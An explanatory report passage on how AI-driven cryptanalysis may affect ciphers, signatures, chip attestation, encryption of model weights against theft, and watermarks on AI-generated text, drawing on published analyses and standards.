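Aumasson, who helped to design the BLAKE family of hash functions, argued three days after Anthropic's July announcement that language models will not break the symmetric ciphers and hash functions in use today. He reasons that RSA, elliptic curves and lattices have a mathematical structure that lets cryptographers prove things about them but can also help an attacker, whereas the designer of a hash function tries to remove every pattern. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of elementary operations on bits, mixed so that no simpler description of the whole exists. Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares designing a cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and then burying it in cement, and who thinks more intelligence is unlikely to untangle the result.

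Aumasson adds that nearly all attacks on ciphers and hash functions are versions of differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir introduced around 1990. Attackers change the input slightly and look for patterns in how the output changes. Researchers have explored this method for decades, so he thinks AI models are unlikely to discover a wholly new type of attack. The models would also have to run and interpret many experiments, because cryptanalysts often find useful patterns by trial without knowing why they occur.

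The July results support him. HAWK-512, which has a tidy structure, lost up to a third of its strength, while a billion tokens used on AES produced a modest gain against a weakened version. Aumasson considers it perhaps more significant that the model found no stronger attack on AES. But a government could put in a thousand times as much effort, and Anthropic now has better models than the one it used.

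His point about differential cryptanalysis is weaker than it looks. The collision attack on SHA-1 was differential, as he says himself, and so was the one on MD5. Experts had been studying both functions for a decade when Wang and her colleagues found much better ways to apply this known method. An AI model would not have to invent a new type of attack to do the same. The better argument for SHA-256 is its security margin, because practical collisions still reach fewer than half of its steps.

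He also relies on proofs that the overall construction of a cipher or hash function is sound as long as its core is. But he reports that language models found problems in most of the security proofs he asked them to check, which came from papers at EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference. This shows that some of the confidence people had in newer designs was unjustified, and that AI can reveal this quickly. It does not show that any system is insecure, because a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion.

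Aumasson's reassurance does not extend to hash functions that are deliberately given a simple algebraic structure to make them efficient inside zero-knowledge proofs. These functions, of which Poseidon is the best known, lack the messiness that he credits with protecting SHA-3 and BLAKE3. A proof system that relies on Poseidon to show how a developer trained a model may therefore fail even if SHA-256 lasts for decades.

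In the same post, Aumasson said he was confident that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. That broader forecast has looked doubtful since December, although whether it was wrong depends on what the weaknesses are and what he would count as a break. The narrower forecast about ciphers and hash functions is untested, because nobody has named the affected algorithms.

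### Why the old failure rates may no longer apply

The 2.9% yearly failure rate from the five-algorithm example measures exposure in years. If an algorithm fails because somebody does enough work on it, effort is a better measure of exposure than time, and AI greatly increases the effort that attackers can put in. At the 2.9% rate, an algorithm has an 87% chance of lasting five years without a practical break. That chance falls to 65% if AI triples the effective rate, and to 24% if AI multiplies it by ten.

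This calculation exaggerates the danger to a sound algorithm, because no amount of effort will find a flaw that isn't there. If 30 of 100 algorithms had a findable flaw, and experts at the old pace would find one a year, ten times the effort would find all 30 in three years. The other 70 would never fail, and by then people could trust them more than they can trust any algorithm now.

Nobody knows whether the real share of flawed algorithms is 30% or 3%. AI companies could help narrow the range. CIRG asked them to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, since a failed attack is evidence that a system is secure only if people know how hard somebody tried. The companies have mostly published successes, though the lattice papers are an exception. They have also said they will strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop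 new attacks on widely used cryptography. That should slow attackers who rely on those models, but it could also make it harder for outside researchers to test which algorithms are sound.

### The next five years

If Aumasson is right, AES, SHA-2 and SHA-3 will still have almost all their strength in December 2031. Researchers using AI models will break reduced versions with one or two more rounds than they can now, but attacks on the full versions will remain as impractical as the 2011 attack on AES. Most failures will be in new public-key schemes, algebraic hash functions and little-studied ciphers such as LEA.

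If AI has made the old rates obsolete, someone will publish an attack within the next five years that removes roughly 20 bits or more of security from the full version of at least one established cipher or hash function. Standards bodies will also withdraw algorithms with less notice, and users of the next function to fail might get two or three years' warning instead of the 12 that SHA-1's users had. Even then, a practical break of AES-128 by 2031 is unlikely, because an attack that removed 20 bits would still leave more than 100 bits.

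Both views imply more trouble for public-key cryptography than for ciphers and hash functions, and the evidence against the old rates for public-key cryptography is already strong. In five months, AI models weakened a signature candidate, found a new line of attack on the lattices behind the main post-quantum standards, and found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. A planner can reasonably keep the historical rate for AES and SHA-256, at least until somebody attacks more of their rounds. For signatures and key delivery, the historical rate is better treated as a minimum. RSA and elliptic curves also face the quantum deadline, even if AI finds nothing more.

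Aumasson's forecast will get its first real test when governments or the companies name the affected algorithms. If any of those algorithms is a cipher or a hash function, the forecast will have failed about four months after he made it.

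## Attestation of AI chips and software

Attestation uses digital signatures at almost every step, so doubts about their security matter more for attestation than for mechanisms that rely mainly on hash functions. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that train AI models, publishes only outlines of how attestation works on them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100, a widely used chip from 2022. They intercepted traffic between the chip and its driver, the software that operates it, and compared it with Nvidia's patents and published code.

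### From a fused key to a checked report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into each chip's fuses. Nobody can rewrite this key, and only a small security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The key that signs this certificate has its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root key that Nvidia itself vouches for.

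When the chip starts, permanent code in the silicon runs first, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it. The chip then hashes its firmware and mixes the hash with its fused secret to produce a new key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware produces a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, completing a chain of five certificates.

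An inspector first checks the whole certificate chain, using their own copy of the root certificate in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplies it. They also check with an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The chip then sends a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The inspector checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's signed list of the hashes that approved firmware should produce, and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

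An inspector who checks a 2029 attestation report in 2037 will need Nvidia's list of approved hashes and its record of revoked certificates from 2029. The parties should store copies of both, because Nvidia may no longer provide them.

The H100's report covers only the H100. The program that trains or runs a model starts on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor, and Nvidia's protection works only with that processor's protected mode, which produces a separate report on the software loaded there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement for Blackwell, a later generation of Nvidia chips. The inspector receives one report from Intel's system, TDX, and another from the Nvidia chip, which releases the keys for its encrypted links only after the checks succeed. A developer can release the key to encrypted model weights at the same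 point.

Nvidia's attestation signatures use ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the P-384 curve. Published attacks leave P-384 with about 192 bits of security. Nvidia lists ECDSA on P-384 and the hash function SHA-384, a member of the SHA-2 family, for every attesting part of the switch units in its GB200 racks, which hold Blackwell chips. Its open-source software for checking attestations uses the same pair for the H100 chip.

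| Step | Algorithm on the H100 | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key in the fuses | ECDSA on P-384 | No |
| Check on the first replaceable firmware | RSA with 3,072 bits, judging by field lengths in Nvidia's published driver code | The firmware can, but the permanent code that checks it cannot |
| Fingerprints of the firmware | SHA-384 | Partly, because permanent code starts the process |
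| Attestation key and report signature | ECDSA on P-384 | Unclear, because the details are proprietary |
| Nvidia's certificates | ECDSA on P-384 | Yes, except that the chip's own certificate always refers to the fused key |
| The inspector's software | Must match the chip | Yes |

Nvidia ships much of the chip's firmware with its drivers, so installing a new driver often updates the firmware too. But everything else depends on the parts that no driver can change.

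### The doubt about 256-bit curves

The NSA's December advisory tells owners to look for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic code of the Go programming language, took this as a warning about the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that they are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, and he would expect to see them in the advisory with or without a new attack.

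Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment but not P-256, which is supposed to be stronger. This supports Valsorda, though Garrett allows that the NSA may simply know of no equipment that can handle P-256 but not P-384. But on 15 March 2027, a little over three months after the announcement, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Garrett notes that it will still trust those with 2,048-bit RSA keys. A browser maker has little reason to risk locking users out of websites at such short notice just to tidy up.

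Nvidia's use of P-384 therefore looks fortunate. AMD also signs its reports on that curve, but Intel's TDX uses P-256. A forger who could not fake a Blackwell chip's report might still fake the Intel report that accompanies it, which is the one that covers the developer's software.

P-384 is not necessarily safe either. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, cites an outside analyst's guess that a new method might cut the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 operations to somewhere between 2^64 and 2^85, and he stresses that this is speculation. If the method cut the exponent for P-384 in proportion, breaking P-384 would take between 2^96 and 2^128 operations. The attacker in the earlier example, with a million machines, would then need at least 2,500 years to break P-384, compared with between 18 seconds and about 15 months for P-256. On those figures, P-384 would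 probably outlive a chip sold in 2027, but only if the method did not improve again.

### Location checks, licences and guarantees

Most proposals for governing chips after sale need the chip to sign something, to check somebody else's signature, or both.

*Location checks* would help governments find smuggled chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that an ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. A server at a known place can work out the chip's maximum distance by timing how long the chip takes to sign and return a random number. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer unless somebody near the server has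 a copy of the chip's key. The same paper proposes recognising a graphics chip by small differences in the timing of its memory. This would be a useful second source of evidence because it needs no key from the manufacturer and would not fail along with the signature algorithm.

*Renewable licences* reverse the roles of signer and checker. A regulator or the manufacturer signs each licence, and the chip checks it and runs at full speed only while the licence is valid. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop when its licence ran out. If the signature algorithm fails, an owner can forge new licences indefinitely, and the chip will accept them because it can't tell them from real ones. The regulator may not notice, since it receives no information from a chip whose owner has stopped applying for licences.

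*Hardware-enabled guarantees* are a more ambitious proposal, in which a tamper-resistant processor next to the AI chip enforces agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Governments could change the rules later by sending signed updates. Signatures on messages to and from the chip must be trustworthy for as long as it is in service, so a broken signature algorithm would harm this design the most.

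As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to be legally required anywhere. Location checks have come closest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting 180 days after enactment. The Commerce Department could also add this condition to individual export licences without new legislation. Nvidia has written location software that customers can choose to install. The other two, licences and guarantees, are still research proposals, and Nvidia opposes building remote shut-off switches into its products. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or disabled from abroad, which Nvidia denied.

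### Two clocks

The US government approved ECDSA for its own use in 2000, and the scheme lasted 26 years before the warnings of December 2026. Trusted hardware has a much worse record. The table lists five systems from which researchers obtained attestation keys, or the secrets behind them, by exploiting flaws in design or firmware, in some cases with the machine in their possession.

| Trusted hardware | Launched | Failure disclosed | Time between | Recovery |
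|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, first generation | August 2015 | August 2018 | 3 years | Processor update and new keys, from August 2018 |
| AMD Epyc, first generation | June 2017 | August 2019 | 26 months | No complete fix by software |
| AMD Epyc, third generation | March 2021 | August 2021 | 5 months | No fix for chips already sold |
| Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon | April 2021 | August 2022 | 16 months | Processor update, from August 2022 |
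| Intel TDX | December 2023 | October 2025 | 22 months | None planned, because Intel does not promise protection against this kind of physical access |

The average time to failure is 21 months, compared with 18 years for MD5, SHA-1 and DES. Both averages exclude systems that have not failed, but including them would close the tenfold gap only if a great many chips remained unbroken.

Some AI governance proposals assume that the machine's owner is the adversary. Intel's and AMD's customers usually worry instead about a cloud company's staff or other customers on the same machine, so the manufacturers can reasonably leave attackers with a laboratory and unlimited time out of their threat models. A government hiding a training run could be such an attacker, because it has the chips in its own building.

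These failures could suggest that the signature algorithm hardly matters. If attackers can extract a chip generation's keys within a few years, forgers will target the hardware, and money would be better spent on tamper-resistant packaging than on better signatures. Garrett makes a similar comparison for trusted platform modules (TPMs), the small security chips that hold keys in most computers. He guesses that extracting a key from one costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, he would rather keep a weak key in a TPM than a strong key on a disk, which is sound reasoning for a single machine.

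Extracting keys from a large fleet is expensive because an attacker has to open the chips one at a time. If each extraction costs $30,000, a state that wants false reports from 1,000 chips would pay $30 million. Breaking the manufacturer's root key would instead let it issue certificates for any number of false identities, so attacking the algorithm is cheaper if breaking that one key costs less than $30 million. For 10,000 chips, the threshold is $300 million.

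Algorithms also matter because manufacturers need them to recover from hardware failures. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected mode, explains how this is meant to work. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign a key for each processor family, which in turn signs a certificate for every chip. The chip's key depends on its firmware version, and a one-way function prevents anyone who has the key for an old version from computing the key for a new one. After a leak, AMD can fix the firmware, the chip gets a new key, and inspectors can refuse reports signed with the old one. On some third-generation Epyc processors, researchers obtained the secret from which AMD derives every version of the chip's key, so they could forge reports for any firmware. AMD patched the flaw that first gave them access.

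Every step of that recovery relies on a signature. The chip accepts the repaired firmware because AMD signed it, and the inspector accepts the new key because AMD certified it. Hardware leaks have come every few years, and if the signature algorithm has failed, the next one cannot be fixed remotely. Because of these leaks, a treaty that relied on attestation alone would be in trouble well before 2037 even if P-384 stayed secure for a century.

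### Post-quantum signatures for start-up

Post-quantum signatures are easiest to introduce at start-up, because the manufacturer signs firmware only occasionally and the chip only has to check the signature. For US national security systems, the NSA approves two hash-based schemes for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS, as well as the lattice-based ML-DSA.

The idea behind hash-based signatures is simple. For each bit of a message's fingerprint, the signer prepares two random secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of both. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, according to the bits of the fingerprint. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published list. To forge a signature on a different message, an attacker would need secret numbers that the signer has not revealed, and could get them only by running the hash function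 backwards. (LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this.)

Each set of secrets should sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers. The signer therefore prepares many sets, hashes their public values together in pairs, and keeps pairing the resulting hashes until one remains, which serves as the public key. Twenty rounds of pairing cover 2^20 sets, enough for about a million firmware releases. The public key is small enough to store in fuses.

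LMS signatures suit a component that nobody can replace, because learning to find hash collisions would not make them easy to forge. An attacker would need something closer to a second preimage, which is much harder to find.

The scheme requires a signer to track which sets it has used, because using the same set twice may make forgery possible. A manufacturer with good records can avoid reuse, but depending on such records is dangerous for a chip that signs reports all day and may lose power at any moment. ML-DSA is better suited to signing reports, but its signatures at the level the NSA requires are 4,627 bytes long, 48 times the length of a P-384 signature. Chips need memory for these longer signatures, and the NSA asks buyers to check that new systems have spare memory and processing power for later algorithms.

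Anthropic became less confident in structured lattices in November. ML-DSA relies on them, so a cautious designer would combine it with a different kind of signature. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Its second version can require both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one on the firmware it loads.

The communication standards also have to change. Chips from different manufacturers exchange attestation data through the SPDM protocol. Version 1.4, published in 2025, added post-quantum signatures. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists version 1.1 for its networking chips, including the recent NVLink 6 switch and ConnectX-9. Those chips will need at least new firmware to support post-quantum signatures.

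TPMs are further behind. Garrett says that most of those older than a couple of years support only 2,048-bit RSA, which is slow, and P-256, which is suspect. The industry body that writes the TPM specification has since added post-quantum algorithms. In 2022 the German chipmaker Infineon began selling a TPM that signs with the older algorithms but accepts only firmware updates that carry a hash-based signature. If elliptic curves and RSA failed, Infineon could still securely update that TPM to use a replacement algorithm, provided the hardware could run it. An AI chip maker could also protect the update channel first.

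### Chips already sold

No update can change the P-384 key in an H100's fuses or the permanent code that starts the chip. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA's advice for such equipment is to identify which systems cannot be upgraded, watch them for signs of attack and plan to replace them where necessary. Petersson gives the small-scale precedent of Yubico's security keys for logging in to websites, which cannot take new firmware. When a flaw became known in 2024, customers who wanted a real fix had to buy new keys.

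US policy sets a date for reducing quantum risk only on the government's own machines, so commercial data centres can keep using H100s indefinitely. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs agencies to remove as much of that risk as feasible by 31 December 2030.

An inspector can extend the useful life of old chips by recording new keys early. Suppose the manufacturer finds that new firmware can give a chip an ML-DSA key, derived from the fused secret in the same way as the present attestation key. The fused P-384 key has to certify the new key, so an attacker who can forge P-384 signatures can certify a false one. If the inspector records every chip's new public key while P-384 is still secure, the inspector can check later reports against that register without trusting the old key again. The inspector would have to update the register whenever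 the firmware changed, because the new key would change too.

If P-384 fails before anyone has made the register, no remote message can prove that a new key comes from a genuine chip. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre and enrol the chips by hand. At five minutes a chip, a site with 100,000 chips would take four inspectors a year.

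## Encryption of model weights

Anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Encryption has to protect the weights in storage, in transit between data centres and while a chip computes with them. In each case a symmetric cipher encrypts the weights, and a separate system guards the key and delivers it to the right machine.

### Keys that protect other keys

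Developers usually protect stored weights with envelope encryption. Software generates a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt the weights with AES. It then encrypts that key with a master key, which stays inside a hardware security module or a similar key service, and stores the encrypted key next to the file. When a server needs the weights, it proves its identity to the key service, which decrypts the 256-bit key and returns it. The master key is easy to replace because only the 32-byte key has to be re-encrypted, not the weights, which take up terabytes for frontier models according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research institute RAND (2024).

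Two data centres that share no secret need public-key cryptography to agree on a key, which AES then uses to encrypt the traffic between them. An eavesdropper who records the traffic also gets the public-key messages that set up the key.

The weights have to be readable inside the chip, because calculating on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing limits the exposure by keeping the readable copy in a protected region. Once the chip has passed attestation, the key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only that region can decrypt it. Most designs use public-key cryptography for this step too.

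### Why the cipher should outlast the key delivery

How long a stolen copy of the weights stays unreadable depends on where the thief got it. A thief who copies the encrypted weights and their encrypted key from a disk has to break AES if the master key is also symmetric, as it often is. A thief who recorded the weights in transit can attack the key exchange instead.

AES with a 256-bit key has a very large security margin. Even a quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm at a million steps a second would take about 10^25 years to find the key. If a new mathematical attack removed 100 bits of security, breaking the cipher would still take 270 million times as much work as guessing a 128-bit key.

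Key delivery by RSA or elliptic curves has no comparable safety margin. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms that their findings affect, but they recommend a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which would not repair a broken symmetric cipher. The NSA is telling owners of sensitive systems to adopt CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms, which drops RSA and elliptic curves and keeps AES with 256-bit keys.

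A developer can reduce the risk by delivering the key with a hybrid of elliptic-curve key exchange and ML-KEM. Two sites can also avoid public-key cryptography if a courier carries a symmetric key between them. That is practical for a company with a handful of data centres, but not for one that sends weights to hundreds of customers.

### How long weights are worth stealing

The shelf life of a model's weights is how long a readable copy could still do damage, counted from the day an outsider could first copy the encrypted file. Recording an encrypted transfer is useful to an attacker only if the key exchange is broken before the shelf life ends.

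For a company worried about competitors, the best evidence is how soon people can download an equally good model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is behind by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

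Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions. The private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain.

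These lags start from a model's public release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes a model six months before its release gains those six months, which raises the longest estimate to 16 months. The estimates also assume that people keep releasing strong open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing Kimi, so the 93-day lag would probably have been the same.

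Keeping a model's weights secret achieves little once a freely available model can do the same things, though those abilities may stay dangerous for decades. For cyber attacks, open models seem to catch up within months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a lag of six to seven months, longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 finding that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Secrecy stays useful for a long time when open developers leave an ability out, by choice or because the law requires it. If a closed model could help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous and no open model could, the closed model's weights might need protection for decades.

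RAND thinks a thief might also infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that losing such know-how could erode a technological lead. But it also notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival could get it more easily from those sources than from a recording of encrypted weights that may stay unreadable for years.

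The strongest reason for weight encryption to last a long time is that models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. If a hospital or an army trained a model on its own records, the weights stay sensitive for as long as the records do, no matter how good freely available models become.

### A copy recorded in December 2026

Suppose a developer sends the weights of its best model, a terabyte of data, from one data centre to another on 5 December 2026. AES-256 encrypts the file, and an elliptic-curve exchange sets up the key. A foreign intelligence service taps the line and saves the whole transfer, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. If the developer moves to post-quantum key exchange in 2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to, that will make later transfers safer but not this recording.

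If the developer released the model that day, the lags above imply that a free equivalent would appear between March and October 2027. If the model was six months ahead of anything public, the equivalent might not appear until April 2028.

| Recording readable in | What could have broken the key exchange | Commercial loss | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | A better mathematical attack; IBM's planned quantum computer for that year would be too small | Small, because free models have been as good for one to two years | Any methods still in use; private practice at attacking products that still run the model; dangerous abilities that free models lack |
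| 2033 | A mathematical attack, or a quantum computer like the one IBM plans for that year | Practically none | Confidential training data; dangerous abilities that free models still lack |
| 2040 | Either, after seven more years of work on both | None | The same as in 2033, but the model is much cheaper to run |

The last row matters because cheaper hardware lets more people run an old model. Suppose that running it takes a $300,000 server in 2026 and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Equivalent hardware would then cost about $27,000 in 2033 and $2,300 in 2040. An intelligence service can afford the server in 2026, but by 2040 almost anyone who obtained the file from that service could run the model.

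Exposure of an ordinary commercial model's weights would therefore do little damage in any of the three years, but exposure of a model that has a rare and dangerous ability, or was trained on secrets, could do serious harm in all of them. Developers often do not know which kind they have until they test it, and by then they may have copied the weights between sites several times. Using post-quantum key delivery for every transfer is safer than deciding model by model.

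### Stolen passwords, insiders and copies in memory

Deutscher (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances* that a thief can obtain a key by stealing it from an authorised user or by solving the mathematics behind it. A thief who wants model weights can also copy them without the key while a chip is using them.

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal model weights. One is to break the encryption or login system itself, and RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the basic algorithms. Most of the others need less mathematics and have worked before. For example, staff reuse passwords, criminals trick them into approving a login, and researchers leave extra copies of the weights in places with weaker protection. In a 2023 incident that RAND cites, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

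RAND cites two leaks of leading models, neither of which required cryptanalysis. Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The table shows some of the measures each level adds to those below it.

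| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption and keys | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of at least 128 bits, in storage and across untrusted networks | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption in storage, with keys in a key management system | Weights only on servers, with checks for stray copies |
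| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keys on dedicated machines | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, with the key created and kept inside the protected region | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No back-up route for recovering a key | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

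The required key length stops rising at SL2. Above SL2, nearly all the extra effort goes into limiting who can reach the keys and the decrypted weights. RAND first counts insiders as a threat at SL3, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2. At SL3, RAND would let 20 people copy the weights and 100 run their own code on them with limited output. Some of the experts it consulted wanted access cut to a few dozen people, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

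Limits on outgoing data are especially useful here because they do not depend on cryptography. In RAND's example, a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour would take about 285 years to leak a terabyte. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file, since compressed versions work nearly as well. Leaking a tenth of a terabyte would still take about 28 years. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical, and the limits work only while the weights are much larger than the output that staff legitimately need.

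RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. Such an attacker might well have an unpublished way of breaking a key exchange.

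Under the draft, large transfers of weights between sites go on encrypted physical media instead of a network, so an eavesdropper has no traffic to record. Other traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. This guards against a flaw in one supplier's product but not against a broken algorithm, because the draft does not require the two devices to use different algorithms and leaves most choices of algorithm to other rules. Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt whether long-distance links can be made secure against a state.

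Memory is harder to protect because the weights are unencrypted during computation. The draft calls for tamper protection around every part of the chip that holds unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products fall short of this because their makers do not promise to stop physical attacks.

Broken signatures would be a bigger danger to current weights than broken key exchange. Under the draft, chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a forged signature could let in malicious firmware that switches off memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. A state that decrypts the 2026 recording in 2033 gets a seven-year-old model, but it may get that year's best model if it can forge the signature and get its firmware onto the chips. US deadlines put key exchange a year ahead of signatures, which makes sense for secrets that last for decades.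 For most model weights, signatures should come first when the two compete for money or staff, starting with the signature check built into new chips, because owners cannot change it later.

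## Watermarks and signed labels on AI content

Most model weights lose their commercial value within a few years, but a court or a news archive may need to know a photograph's origin decades after it was made. Cryptography supports only part of what people expect from the watermarks and signed labels that developers put on AI content.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark influences the pick. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. If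 "lovely" and "pleasant" are equally probable descriptions of the weather and only "lovely" is green, "lovely" will appear more often. The lists change at every step, so a reader is unlikely to notice.

A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without the model. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A human-written text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a text of that length will have about 140, which a human writer would reach by chance about once in 130 million texts. In a 20-token text, a 70% share occurs by chance about once in 17, so a sentence or two provides very little evidence of a watermark.

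Google marks text from its Gemini models with a different method, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). In its simplest form, the software draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. The key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The software picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. When the candidates differ, the chosen token has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for unmarked text. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text.

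This leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. A token with probability *p* fills both places with probability *p*² and exactly one place with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and in the second case it wins half the time. It therefore appears with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. The published version runs 30 rounds, each with its own scores. Running a full tournament of that size would take about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome directly. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. The mark is weak where one token is almost certain to come next, as in a famous quotation, because both candidates are then usually the same.

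### What the proofs cover

Google's guarantee about unchanged preferences covers one answer at a time. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard, calling a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even by sending many prompts.

Their method uses the random numbers that the software already needs to pick tokens. The model writes normally until the passage contains enough unpredictable choices. The software then feeds that passage and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and uses the output to pick the next tokens. The detector repeats the calculation and checks whether the text fits the resulting numbers. Anyone who could spot the mark without the key could also distinguish the function's output from true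 randomness, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures and nearly all encryption depend on the same assumption, so few assumptions in cryptography are safer. But a product has to use a specific function, such as HMAC with SHA-256, and its watermark stays secret only as long as that function remains unbroken.

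The mark is also fragile, because even a spelling correction can stop the detector from repeating the calculation. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) addresses this kind of accidental damage. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that it stays readable after some of it changes, which is how a scratched CD can still play. The paper's code looks random without the key, and the mark survives random changes to a fixed share of the text, but the proof needs a stronger assumption. One version relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise, in which an attacker sees whether many different sums of secret bits are odd or even, with some of the answers wrong, and has to work out the bits. Cryptographers expect this problem to resist quantum computers, but somebody could solve it while ciphers and hash functions stayed secure.

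No such assumption protects a watermark against deliberate removal. Zhang, Barak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality, under conditions they expect to become easier to meet as models improve. The historical failure rates of algorithms can therefore help estimate how long a watermark will stay secret, but not how often it will survive attempts to remove it.

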